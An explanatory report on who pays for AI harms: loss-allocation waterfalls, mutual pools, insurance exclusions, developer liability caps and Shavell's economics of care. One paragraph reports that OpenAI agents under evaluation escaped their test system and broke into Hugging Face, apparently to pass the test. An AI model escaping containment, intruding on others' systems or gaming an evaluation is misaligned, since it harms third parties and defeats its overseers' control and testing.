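# Loss-allocation waterfalls and mutual compensation funds for harms caused by AI systems

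## How losses are divided into layers

A loss-allocation waterfall is a rule, set in advance, for who pays when harm occurs. It puts several payers in order, and each pays up to a set amount before the next pays anything. A mutual compensation fund is money that firms in an industry pool to pay for harm that any one of them causes. The fund is often one step in the waterfall. Clearing houses (which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets), nuclear operators and shipowners already use arrangements of this kind, and several proposals would extend them to AI.

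The victim bears the loss if nobody else pays. According to *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026), an article in the French trade press, the bank JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer. The loss may instead fall on the deployer, the company that uses an AI model in its own product or operations. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the courts made the airline honour it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a typical failure. That report is a plan for an AI insurance market, and its lead author works for a company in that business. The next layer is the developer, the company that builds and supplies the model. Either company may have an insurer. After them could come an industry fund and then the state, which tends to pay for disasters whether or not it promised to. The law does not always settle which of these parties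 must pay. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were still split in October 2026 over bringing back rules specific to AI.

### The layer formula

A developer can pay a $2m claim out of revenue, but layers matter once a loss is too large for any single payer to cover in full.

The *retention* is the first part of a loss, which the firm pays from its own money before anyone else pays. It is the simplest form of *skin in the game*. The loss above the retention is divided into *layers*. A layer is a slice of the loss, from a lower amount to an upper amount, that one payer covers. The lower amount is the layer's *attachment point*. The *waterfall* is the set of layers in order, with the payer for each. Insurers often draw the same thing from the bottom up and call it a coverage tower, as Trout and colleagues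 do for AI catastrophes.

For a loss L, the payer of a layer that attaches at a and has width w owes

min(max(L − a, 0), w)

The inner part, L − a, is the amount by which the loss exceeds the attachment point. Taking the larger of that amount and zero means the payer owes nothing if the loss does not exceed that point. Taking the smaller of the result and w caps the payment at the size of the layer.

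Reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy from other insurers, ordinarily divides losses this way. *Modern Computational Methods in Reinsurance Optimization* (2025) gives an example with one layer that attaches at 3 million and pays at most 5 million, and another that attaches at 8 million and pays at most 8 million. The upper layer starts where the lower one stops, at 3 + 5 = 8 million. If it attached at 9 million instead, neither layer would cover losses between 8 and 9 million.

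In a hypothetical scheme for AI, the developer has a retention of $100m, an insurer pays the next $400m, an industry pool pays the next $2bn, and the state pays everything above $2.5bn. A loss of $900m costs the developer min(900, 100) = $100m, the insurer min(900 − 100, 400) = $400m, and the pool min(900 − 500, 2,000) = $400m. The state pays nothing because the loss is below its attachment point of $2.5bn.

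| Loss | Developer (first $100m) | Insurer (next $400m) | Pool (next $2bn) | State (above $2.5bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60m | $60m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $300m | $100m | $200m | 0 | 0 |
| $900m | $100m | $400m | $400m | 0 |
| $4bn | $100m | $400m | $2bn | $1.5bn |

The developer bears all of the smallest loss and 2.5% of the largest. Once a loss passes $100m, further harm doesn't increase what the developer pays directly, though it may well lead to higher premiums and a damaged reputation later. Most of the argument about pooling and care starts from this cap on direct payments.

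A waterfall can make the developer pay part of the losses above its retention. *A Hybrid Framework for Reinsurance Optimization* (2025) uses a version of the formula in which the party passing on the risk keeps a fraction of each layer. If the developer kept a tenth of the insurer's layer and a tenth of the pool's, the $900m loss would cost it $100m + $40m + $40m = $180m, and each further dollar of harm in the pool's layer would cost it ten cents.

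The formula also assumes that L is known, but the parties may dispute it. Suppose a flaw in one model produces 900 claims of $1m each, at 900 different deployers, and the developer is answerable for all of them. If the contracts treat the flaw as a single loss, the split is $100m, $400m and $400m, as before. If they treat each claim as a separate loss, every claim falls within the retention and the developer pays all $900m. Trout and colleagues want insurers to consider defining what makes claims related, because they worry about *accumulation risk*, the chance that one cause produces many claims at once. They report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

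Annual limits cause a similar problem. An insurer typically caps what it will pay in a year, and often what it will pay on each claim. If the $900m loss comes in March, it uses up the insurer's $400m for the year. The developer would then bear all of a $300m loss in September, paying its $100m retention again plus the remaining $200m, because the insurer has reached its limit and the pool attaches only at $500m. Some contracts contain a reinstatement clause, which restores the limit after a loss.

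Trout and colleagues distinguish a self-insured retention, which sits outside the policy limit, from a deductible. With a $100m retention and a $400m limit, cover runs up to $500m, as in the example. If the $100m were instead a deductible that counted against the limit, the insurer would pay at most $300m and cover would stop at $400m, leaving a $100m gap below the pool.

### Whose money is in a layer

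A layer's name can be misleading about who bears the loss. A *captive* is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. If the "insurer" in the example were the developer's captive and had bought no reinsurance, the developer's own group would be paying $500m of the $900m, and the insurance policy would have transferred almost no risk outside the group.

A *mutual* is an insurer owned by the firms it insures, so the members carry each other's losses. Mutuals and captives overlap. Trout and colleagues call their proposed insurer for leading AI developers both an industry mutual and a group captive. *Captive Insurance Companies*, from the US state insurance regulators' association (NAIC), lists risk retention groups as a type of captive, but the NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms* describes such a group as an insurer that spreads liability risks among its members. For a waterfall, the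 important difference is how many separate firms bear the losses.

*Mutualization* is the sharing of one member's loss among all members. Suppose the industry pool has five members with equal shares and owes $400m of the $900m loss. Each member owes $80m of that, including the one that caused the harm. That member pays $180m in total, and the other four together pay $320m for harm they did not cause.

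They can pay before or after. Members of a clearing house pay into a *default fund* beforehand, to cover another member's failure. If the AI pool collected its full $2bn this way, each member would hand over $400m before anything had happened. The alternative is a *retrospective premium*, a contribution that members owe only after a loss. That costs nothing in quiet years, but each member must then find its $80m at what is probably a bad moment for the whole industry. If the firm responsible has gone bankrupt, either the other four pay $100m each or the pool is $80m short. (Insurers also speak of "retrospective rating", which is something else: they adjust the price of a single policy to the losses that actually occurred.)

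Members can contribute equally, or their contributions can be *risk-rated*, meaning riskier members pay more. Equal contributions are easy to agree on, but they charge careless and careful members the same amount. Risk-rating requires someone to measure each member's risk.

The top layer is the *backstop*, a government promise to pay losses above a stated amount. US states also run *guaranty funds*, which take over what a failed insurer owed its policyholders. Unlike a backstop, a guaranty fund is triggered by the insurer's failure, so the loss may be of ordinary size.

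### Liability, funding and compensation

*Liability* is about who is legally responsible, *funding* is about whose money pays, and *compensation* is about what the victim gets. People who argue about AI funds often confuse these questions, which can have quite different answers.

Suppose the victims in the example lost $1.2bn in total, of which $300m is a kind of loss the law does not cover. A court holds the developer liable for the remaining $900m, which the developer, the insurer and the pool pay in the proportions already given. The victims receive $900m, minus any legal fees they owe, and bear the other $300m themselves. Uncovered losses of this kind are common. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers, but someone who has lost only money cannot claim under it and would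 need another ground to sue.

The waterfall divides only funding, so a limit on a layer does not limit liability. If the state's promise in the example stopped at $10bn, a developer liable for $12bn would still owe the last $2bn. A legislature could also cap the liability itself, but EU countries may not do so for harms within that directive. Its recitals rule out financial ceilings in national law and contract terms that limit what the injured person can claim.

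The directive also allows health systems, social security and insurance schemes to compensate people regardless of whether anyone is liable. Some EU countries compensate people harmed by medicines that had no defect.

Whoever pays the victim may not bear the loss in the end, because they may have *recourse*, the right to recover the money from the party responsible. Under the directive, a person injured by a product containing another firm's faulty component can claim the full amount from either manufacturer, and the two then divide the loss between themselves. The directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to seek recourse against a small software company whose software it uses. An insurer's right of recourse is called subrogation. In the $900m case, a pool that paid $400m and later recovered $150m from a negligent supplier would have borne $250m. If the pool could recover the full $400m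 from the developer, it would have been lending the money rather than sharing the loss.

*Exclusive liability* directs all victims' claims for a kind of harm to one party and shields the others from those claims. As Trout and colleagues point out, it usually determines only whom victims may sue. The party they sue can still seek to recover the money from the others, so it may not be the one that finally pays.

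What a victim has to prove varies too. Say an AI-controlled machine crushes a warehouse worker's hand:

- Under *fault-based liability*, the worker must show that a company was careless.
- Under *strict liability*, carelessness doesn't matter, but the worker must still connect the injury to something the company answers for. In the EU directive that means a defect in the product, though courts may presume the defect or the causal link where the technology makes proof too difficult.
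- Under *no-fault compensation*, the worker shows an injury from a listed cause and gets paid. Workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work "without regard to fault" in the NAIC definition, is the familiar example.

The directive's term for strict liability is "no-fault liability", which is easy to mistake for no-fault compensation. A manufacturer can still avoid liability, for instance by proving that the best scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

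### Paying victims and keeping firms careful

A scheme for AI losses should get victims paid and leave firms with good reason to prevent the harm, but money that helps with one aim can hurt the other.

*Moral hazard* means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. In the example, a developer deciding whether to spend $50m on more testing might count only the $100m it could lose, not the $900m of harm.

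A firm is *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause, so liability beyond what it can pay does not deter it. A developer with $300m in assets and no insurance can lose at most $300m, however large the disaster, and its victims are not compensated for any harm beyond that.

Without the insurer and the pool, the developer may still pay only $300m of the $900m loss, leaving the victims to bear the other $600m. Including them compensates the victims but reduces the developer's stake from $300m to $100m, unless premiums, risk-rated contributions or inspections make up the difference. How far they do is the main open question about these schemes.

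Several kinds of evidence bear on whether pooling losses makes participants less careful. Economic models predict when it should. Clearing houses, nuclear pools, shipowners' mutuals and vaccine funds provide historical evidence, but each grew up around its own risks and regulators, and none dealt with anything that changes as quickly as AI. Statistical studies of insurance and guarantee funds come closest to measuring the effect on behaviour. The evidence on AI itself is thinner and consists of current contracts and law, some early cases, and proposals.

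## Who pays for AI harms today

A company that loses a lawsuit over something its AI model did can seek reimbursement from the developer under their contract, claim on its insurance, or pay from its own funds. If these sources don't cover the full amount, the victim bears the rest of the loss unless a court lets them collect from the developer directly. Nobody planned this order of payers, and it has gaps that a designed waterfall would probably avoid.

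### What developers owe their customers

OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a business customer at what that customer paid it in the twelve months before the event, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the think tank CSIS. Anthropic and other model suppliers offer similar terms. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted by CSIS, says these contracts typically include no warranty about how the model will perform.

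The cap therefore depends on the price of the service, not the size of the harm. Suppose a recruitment firm pays $200,000 a year for a model, and the model screens out older applicants. The applicants sue the firm and win $5m. The firm can recover at most $200,000 from the developer, or 4% of the loss, even if the fault lay entirely in the model.

Intellectual property is the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google (for its Vertex AI service) give their customers an *indemnity*, a promise to bear someone else's loss, against claims that a model infringed somebody's rights. According to CSIS, the indemnity does not cover wrongful death, bodily injury, employment discrimination, defamation, market manipulation, AI-driven fraud and cyberattacks, regulators' penalties, or harm from systems that act autonomously. The twelve-month cap still applies to these harms, which include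 most of what people worry about when they think of AI accidents.

CSIS defends the developers by arguing that they can't yet price their own exposure, so nobody should expect them to take on their customers' exposure as well. This explains why a developer would want the cap, but not why the deployer is the better party to hold the risk. A deployer knows how it uses the model and can add checks or human oversight. But it knows much less than the developer about how the model is likely to fail, and it can't retrain the model.

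Bargaining power may explain more. There are only a handful of suppliers, so even large deployers routinely report accepting terms they would refuse from any other kind of vendor. A December 2025 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cited by CSIS, found that small and medium-sized businesses carry liabilities that neither the developers nor the biggest deployers will accept. Some deployers, like JPMorgan, pass the loss on to their own customers.

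However, a contract binds only its parties. The rejected applicants never agreed to OpenAI's terms or anyone else's, so the cap wouldn't stop them from suing the developer for the full $5m if the law gave them a claim. The cap limits what the deployer can recover from the developer. How much it protects the developer depends on whom victims can sue, which courts have barely begun to settle. CSIS cites *Mobley v. Workday*, an ongoing class action over algorithmic discrimination, as a test of what happens when plaintiffs sue the deployer and not the company that built the model.

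### What insurers cover

Many deployers probably have insurance for AI losses that they didn't ask for. Trout and colleagues report that the great majority of the risk from AI agents falls under *silent coverage*, meaning cyber, professional or general liability policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers have mostly not charged for that risk. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks.

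Silent coverage compensates victims but gives businesses little incentive to take care. An insurer that doesn't know its customer runs an AI agent cannot charge more for a badly supervised one or insist on better testing. Trout and colleagues cite two surveys that suggest underwriters know little about their customers' use of AI. In one, nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

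Insurers have begun to withdraw this cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which publishes the standard policy wording that many US insurers use, wrote template exclusions for generative AI, and the one for commercial general liability took effect on January 1, 2026. Some insurers drafted their own, including W.R. Berkley, which proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI played a part. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. The Information reported in April that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. Other insurers still cover AI but add a *sub-limit*, which caps payment for AI losses at a small fraction of the policy's overall limit.

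The 80% figure is the share of requests to exclude AI that regulators granted, but insurers don't have to use that permission. AIG, for example, obtained it and has said it has no current plans to use it. CSIS forecasts that the next round of renewals will be the first in which exclusions are normal.

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, published a table that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of corporate insurance. The table, adapted from work by the broker Aon, is often quoted but also needs to be read with care. Of its 112 cells, 13 show cover as available, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded. CSIS calls it a map of what insurers do not cover.

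But most cells in such a table would show no cover for any well-insured risk. Nobody expects a cyber policy to pay for a broken leg. If every one of the 14 risks had full cover under exactly one type of policy, 14 cells would show cover and 98 would not, which is a worse ratio than the real one. What matters is whether each risk has at least one policy that responds to it, and here the picture is mixed:

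- Bodily injury and physical damage from defective AI remain insurable under product liability and general liability policies.
- Standalone cyber policies cover privacy and security breaches.
- Employment practices policies cover discrimination by hiring tools.
- Patent claims need a specialty policy, and lost financial assets need a crime policy that most companies don't buy.
- Some AI risks have no cover under any of the eight types.

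The table also predates the ISO exclusion. An insurer that adds the exclusion to a general liability policy could remove some of the cover for injury and damage, which is among the most important on the list.

### Why insurers hold back

The insurance industry judges whether private insurers can take on a new kind of risk using nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out in 1982. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI risks and found that these failed three criteria outright, raised problems on five and passed one.

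AI harms are hard to insure partly because insurers know little about how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and acknowledged that most answers were based on opinion rather than data, because insurers collect little of this information. Without it, they can't tell careful firms from careless ones, so they must charge both a similar price, which is most attractive to the careless firms.

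Insurers also don't know what a typical AI loss costs. CSIS illustrates this with the C$812 that Air Canada lost because its chatbot invented a refund policy, the $25m that the engineering firm Arup lost to fraudsters using deepfakes of its executives, a $110m defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5bn copyright settlement over how it obtained training material. The sums span six orders of magnitude and arise from very different kinds of event, and the Google figure is only what the plaintiff demanded. An insurer that separated these kinds of loss would face a narrower range of sums for each, but would have fewer cases of each.

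A few specialist insurers explicitly cover AI harms. In June 2026 CFC added explicit AI terms to seven kinds of policy. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and now insures its performance. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance before they agree to cover a firm. These policies are the most likely to make a firm more careful, because the insurer looks at the system before taking the risk. They cover at most $25m to $50m per customer.

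A hypothetical case shows how the different policies change the split. A health-software company pays $2m a year for a model, has $20m in assets, and owes injured patients $60m after the model gives dangerous advice. In this example, the patients sue only the company, the company recovers a full year's fees from the model's developer, and the insurer makes no claim on that money.

| The deployer's insurance | Developer pays | Insurer pays | Deployer pays | Patients go without |
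|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m policy that doesn't mention AI | $2m | $50m | $8m | 0 |
| Same policy with an AI exclusion | $2m | 0 | $20m | $38m |
| AI exclusion, plus a $25m specialty policy | $2m | $25m | $20m | $13m |

The exclusion moves $50m of loss away from the insurer. The deployer takes on $12m of it before its money runs out, and the patients bear the other $38m. The developer's share doesn't change. Exclusions may make deployers more careful or deter them from using AI, but unless victims can recover money from the developer, exclusions put no new direct pressure on it.

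Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study US insurance and tort law, argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability are exaggerated. They have a point about ordinary losses: silent coverage still exists, at least one large insurer has an exclusion it is not using, and specialist products have appeared within a few years of the technology. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI threats, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% extra for it. Nobody knows the right price, so 10% may not be enough. The case for optimism is weaker for losses in the hundreds of millions, which far exceed the cover that specialists sell.

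### What the loss record shows

Insurers usually set prices by looking at past claims. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright disputes make up the early record, and companies that merely use AI in their business rarely appear in it.

These counts do not show that deployers are safe, because they depend on harm becoming public. A copyright suit against a famous developer makes the news, while a firm whose AI agent sends a wrong invoice will usually settle with the customer and tell no one. Lawsuits are also slow, and many deployers started using agents only recently. An insurer also cannot learn from a count of suits how much anyone paid.

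Other tallies show fast growth but give different totals. CSIS cites figures from Testudo Global, a specialist AI insurer, showing that the cumulative number of US lawsuits involving generative AI rose 978%, or almost elevenfold, between 2021 and 2025. The starting number must have been small, and a cumulative count can never fall. Wolfe Research estimated about 800 AI-related consumer suits against US businesses in 2025 alone, more than three times the number in the study that Sellers describes. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% in a year. The differences probably come from what each source counts as an AI case.

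Even a perfect record might not help for long. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers can't build this market in the ordinary way, by selling a little cover, collecting claims and then expanding, because the technology changes faster than the data accumulates. They estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025. They have a commercial interest in their proposed remedy, which is to price policies on tests of the AI system itself, but the problem they describe is real. Claims from 2024 mostly involve chatbots, while an insurer writing a policy now has to cover agents that can spend money and run code.

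### One fault, many claims

Insurance works because losses at different customers mostly happen independently. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1m. An insurer covering all of them should expect to pay about $10m a year. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed $20m less than once in 500 years, so the insurer can pay claims with a modest reserve.

Now suppose that all 1,000 use the same model and the only danger is a defect that hits them all at once, again with a 1% chance per year. The expected cost is still $10m a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1bn in the other one. To be able to pay, it needs access to fifty times as much money as before, and it must recover the cost of holding that money through its premiums.

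The real market lies between these two cases. Trout and colleagues find that three suppliers are behind more than 80% of deployments. If those suppliers had equal shares, a defect in one company's models could reach about 27% of deployers, or about 270 claims in the example. Fewer deployers would suffer a loss, because they use different versions for different purposes and some have safeguards that would catch the fault. Nobody has good figures for how much this reduces losses. CSIS compares the danger to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which spread from one supplier of conventional software to its many customers.

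Insurers seem to fear this risk most. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry can't afford a single provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

Trout and colleagues recommend that for now insurers exclude accumulation risks they can't insure, such as losses from the failure of an upstream model provider. This would help insurers stay solvent, but deployers would lose cover when the developer is at fault and the contract lets them recover no more than a year's fees. Several proposals for industry pools and government backstops aim to fill this gap.

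Shared models also make it harder for deployers to pool losses. A pool of 1,000 firms that all depend on one developer's model spreads losses from small, unrelated errors well, but it handles a defect in the model badly because every member needs money from the others at the same time.

### What the developers themselves could pay

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300m for emerging AI risks. Kalinich, whose firm arranged the cover, said at the time that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that supply frontier models. CSIS notes that one large company can buy several billion dollars of cover for established risks such as property or marine cargo.

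A single loss can far exceed those insurance limits. Anthropic's $1.5bn copyright settlement was five times OpenAI's reported cover. CSIS describes Anthropic as paying it from its own balance sheet, and Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover it.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the prospectus it submitted to the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. Companies must disclose their risks in a prospectus, and their lawyers tend to list everything, so a warning there is not a prediction. Even so, the passages on insurance are unusually blunt. Anthropic states that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic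 AI-related incident'*). A single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Sellers also found uncapped indemnities in the prospectus, along with rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance. If the indemnities include the intellectual-property promises to customers, Anthropic's liability to the same deployer would be unlimited if a model copied a novel but capped at a year's fees if a model contributed to someone's death.

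A leading developer can have thin insurance and still be able to pay for large losses. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has raised $141bn and has $131bn on hand. The copyright settlement comes to about 1% of the amount on hand. Anthropic is far from judgment-proof for losses of this size, and because it pays most of them itself, it has a strong financial incentive to avoid them. An industry pool that took over such losses could weaken that incentive, and Anthropic's creditors don't need the pool because the company can already pay them.

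Anthropic's cash is less reassuring for much larger losses. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn, so suppliers will have claims on the same money. Trout and colleagues consider a catastrophe with about $100bn in direct damage, and suggest that lost output could reach several trillion dollars if the catastrophe set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover in response. Anthropic might conceivably pay for the direct damage, but no firm could pay for the lost output. A smaller developer whose model did the same harm would run out of money almost immediately.

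To get around the shortage, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored setting up captives, CSIS notes, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. A captive can help a firm set money aside systematically and gives it access to reinsurers. But unless the captive buys reinsurance, it barely changes the developer's incentives. It also offers nothing to deployers.

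A developer deciding how careful to be also weighs costs other than liability. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that delaying or restricting a model for more safety testing could harm the company's competitive position and customer relations. More care could therefore cost a developer sales as well as the money spent on testing, so a developer that expected to pay in full for any accident could still release a model too early.

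### Whom the law holds responsible

All of these payments depend on somebody being liable, and in the United States liability for harm by AI agents remains largely unsettled. Few precedents establish who must pay for the damage or how careful a developer has to be, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). An agent's behaviour depends on both the developer that trained it and the deployer that gave it instructions and access, so each can plausibly blame the other. Some legal experts also doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough for the federal government to use against such harm.

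Developers also seem unsure of their own liability. Anthropic has told investors that agents acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable claims, and that it is uncertain how far its contracts would protect it, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

The Trump administration has made liability central to its policy on AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who formerly led AI policy at the White House, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. When researchers at AI companies warned in September 2026 that AI might wipe out humanity, Bessent accused the companies of also wanting a "liability shield" from the government, and refused to grant one. He told CNBC that the labs "need to take responsibility for themselves" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going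 to destroy humanity*).

Refusing an exemption leaves developers under ordinary law, which may or may not make them pay. The administration has added some pressure. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new federal task force told companies to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but Eastland notes that it did not specify the consequences of failing to do so. The government has not promised to pay anything itself. Bessent's remarks suggest that it doesn't want to, though refusing would be much harder after a disaster.

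The clearest test so far of who pays may come from a case in which the victim was another AI company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation escaped from the test system and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to help themselves pass. Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable. A ruling could clarify how careful a developer must be, but it would be less useful for deciding how to divide a loss between developer and deployer, because OpenAI was both.

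European law will be clearer on some of these points. Under the revised product liability directive, a patient injured by defective medical software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026 will be able to bring a strict liability claim against the manufacturer. The directive will do little for the job applicants in the earlier example, because discrimination alone isn't grounds for a claim under it.

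The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. For now, Europeans harmed by AI systems in ways the product directive doesn't cover must rely on national law. If their claim is based on fault, they will usually have to prove what went wrong inside a system that only the developer can examine.

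## What economic theory says about pooling and care

Suppose an AI developer with $10bn in assets has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100bn of harm. It can cut the chance to 1% by spending $0.3bn a year on care, such as longer testing before release. Expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) then falls from $2bn a year to $1bn. Society gains more than the care costs, so the developer ought to take it.

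If the developer considers only its own money, it won't spend the $0.3bn. It can lose at most $10bn, so the spending would reduce its expected loss by only $0.1bn a year, from $0.2bn to $0.1bn.

### A single firm without insurance

The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the general case. Let x be what a firm spends on care, and p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending. If an accident does harm H, society does best when the firm chooses the x that minimizes

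x + p(x)H

A strictly liable firm with assets A and no insurance will instead minimize

x + p(x) × min(A, H)

A firm that can pay for all the harm it causes bears the same total cost as society, so it takes the right amount of care. If its assets can't cover the harm, it takes too little care, and it takes less as its assets shrink. Shavell showed that a firm with few enough assets takes no care.

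In the example, care reduces the risk by one percentage point, so spending $0.3bn on it is worthwhile for anyone with more than $30bn at stake. The developer has only $10bn at stake. Compulsory insurance, industry pools and capital requirements are meant to make up the missing $20bn, either by giving the developer a larger stake or by giving someone else a stake and some control over what the developer does.

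Fault-based liability gives a stronger incentive than strict liability, because a careful firm owes nothing. If the courts treat the $0.3bn of care as the legal standard, a developer that meets it avoids the whole 2% chance of losing its assets, rather than half of it as under strict liability. That is worth $0.2bn to a developer with $10bn, which is still less than the care costs. But a firm with $20bn would take care under a fault rule, where doing so saves it $0.4bn, and not under strict liability, where it saves $0.2bn. The drawback of a fault rule is that victims of a careful firm's accidents get nothing, and the firm never pays for the risk that remains. Courts must also be able to tell whether a developer was careful, which may be hard for AI.

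The developer chooses whether to run the model at all, which economists call the *activity level*, as well as how careful to be. Without insurance or care, it expects to lose $0.2bn a year to accidents, so it will run any model that earns more than that. It would run a model that earns $0.5bn a year even if that model caused $2bn a year in expected harm. Some kinds of insurance correct the activity level but make the developer less careful.

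### Premiums that follow care and premiums that don't

Suppose the law makes the developer buy $100bn of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. If the insurer can observe care, it charges $2bn a year when the developer takes none and $1bn when it does. Spending $0.3bn on care then saves the developer $1bn in premiums, so it takes care. The developer can pay this annual premium, although it could never pay for the disaster itself.

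If the insurer can't observe whether the developer takes care, it has to charge the same premium either way. The developer has full cover, so it loses nothing in an accident and therefore takes no care. An insurer that foresees this charges $2bn.

| Developer's position | What it saves by halving the risk | Takes care costing $0.3bn? | Takes care costing $0.05bn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0.1bn | No | Yes |
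| Full cover, premium follows care | $1bn | Yes | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | 0 | No | No |

Flat-rate cover therefore leads to less care than no cover, because the developer gives up even the cheap precautions it would have taken to protect its own $10bn. Shavell proved more generally that compulsory full cover leads to efficient care if insurers can observe care, and to no care if they can't.

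In practice, insurers can observe some kinds of care but not others. Shavell's example is an electric utility with a nuclear plant, whose insurer can easily check that a safety device is in place but may not be able to tell how well the utility trains its operators. An insurer could probably confirm that an AI developer had run a set of safety tests, but it would have more trouble finding out whether the developer delayed a release because of the results.

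Even a flat premium discourages the developer from running a model that earns less than the harm it is expected to cause. The developer pays $2bn a year for that harm, so it will no longer run a model that earns only $0.5bn.

The developer would not buy this cover voluntarily. Without insurance, it expects to lose $0.2bn a year, whereas full cover plus care costs $1.3bn. Nine-tenths of the premium pays for harm that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell found that a firm in this position buys no cover if it is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it considers only expected gains and losses. A *risk-averse* firm, which will pay extra for certainty, buys cover only if its assets exceed a critical level.

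Insurance looks much better when the injurer can pay for all the harm it causes. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell 1982) began the analysis with that case, and *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2000) restated the main conclusion that governments have no reason to ban or require liability insurance, even if insurers can't observe care. The injurer bears the full cost of accidents through damages or premiums, so it has an incentive to choose a policy that keeps it careful. The $10bn developer escapes most of that cost, so the argument doesn't hold for it.

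A government could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares this with requiring insurance. An insurance requirement is better if insurers can observe how much care a firm takes. If they can't, either may be better, because an asset requirement leaves the firm's own money at risk but also shuts out poorer firms whose activity would have been worth more than the harm it caused. A requirement of just over $30bn in assets would ensure that any developer still in business spends the $0.3bn on care, but the developer in the example would have to raise another $20bn or close.

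Shavell also found that the premium itself can reduce care. If the developer buys $50bn of cover at a flat 2%, it pays $1bn and has $9bn left. An accident would still bankrupt it, since $50bn of harm remains uncovered, but it would have only that $9bn to lose, so its saving from care drops from $0.1bn to $0.09bn. The effect is small here but would be larger for a firm that spent much of its capital on premiums.

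### Deductibles and imperfect signals of care

Insurers usually leave part of the loss with the customer when they can't observe how much care the customer takes. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) surveys the theory and gives less than full cover as the basic result of moral hazard.

Shavell's 2000 paper uses a numerical example to show how partial cover can preserve the incentive to take care. A $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. With full cover, the injurer skips the precaution, so the premium is $10,000. With $60,000 of cover, the injurer bears the other $40,000, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by 3% of $40,000, or $1,200, which is more than the precaution costs. The insurer can anticipate this and charge 7% of $60,000, or $4,200. The injurer may well prefer this policy because full cover costs much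 more.

The uninsured part could be a fixed sum or a percentage of each loss. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, found that which is better depends on what an outcome reveals about care. If care makes accidents of every size less likely, the best policy includes a deductible. If care affects only whether an accident happens, not how bad it is, and the insurer is risk-neutral, a deductible alone is best. A $5bn accident is then no stronger a sign of carelessness than a $1bn one, so making the customer pay more for it adds risk without improving incentives. But if care also limits the damage, as the ability to shut a model down quickly might, a large loss suggests carelessness, and the customer should pay more of it.

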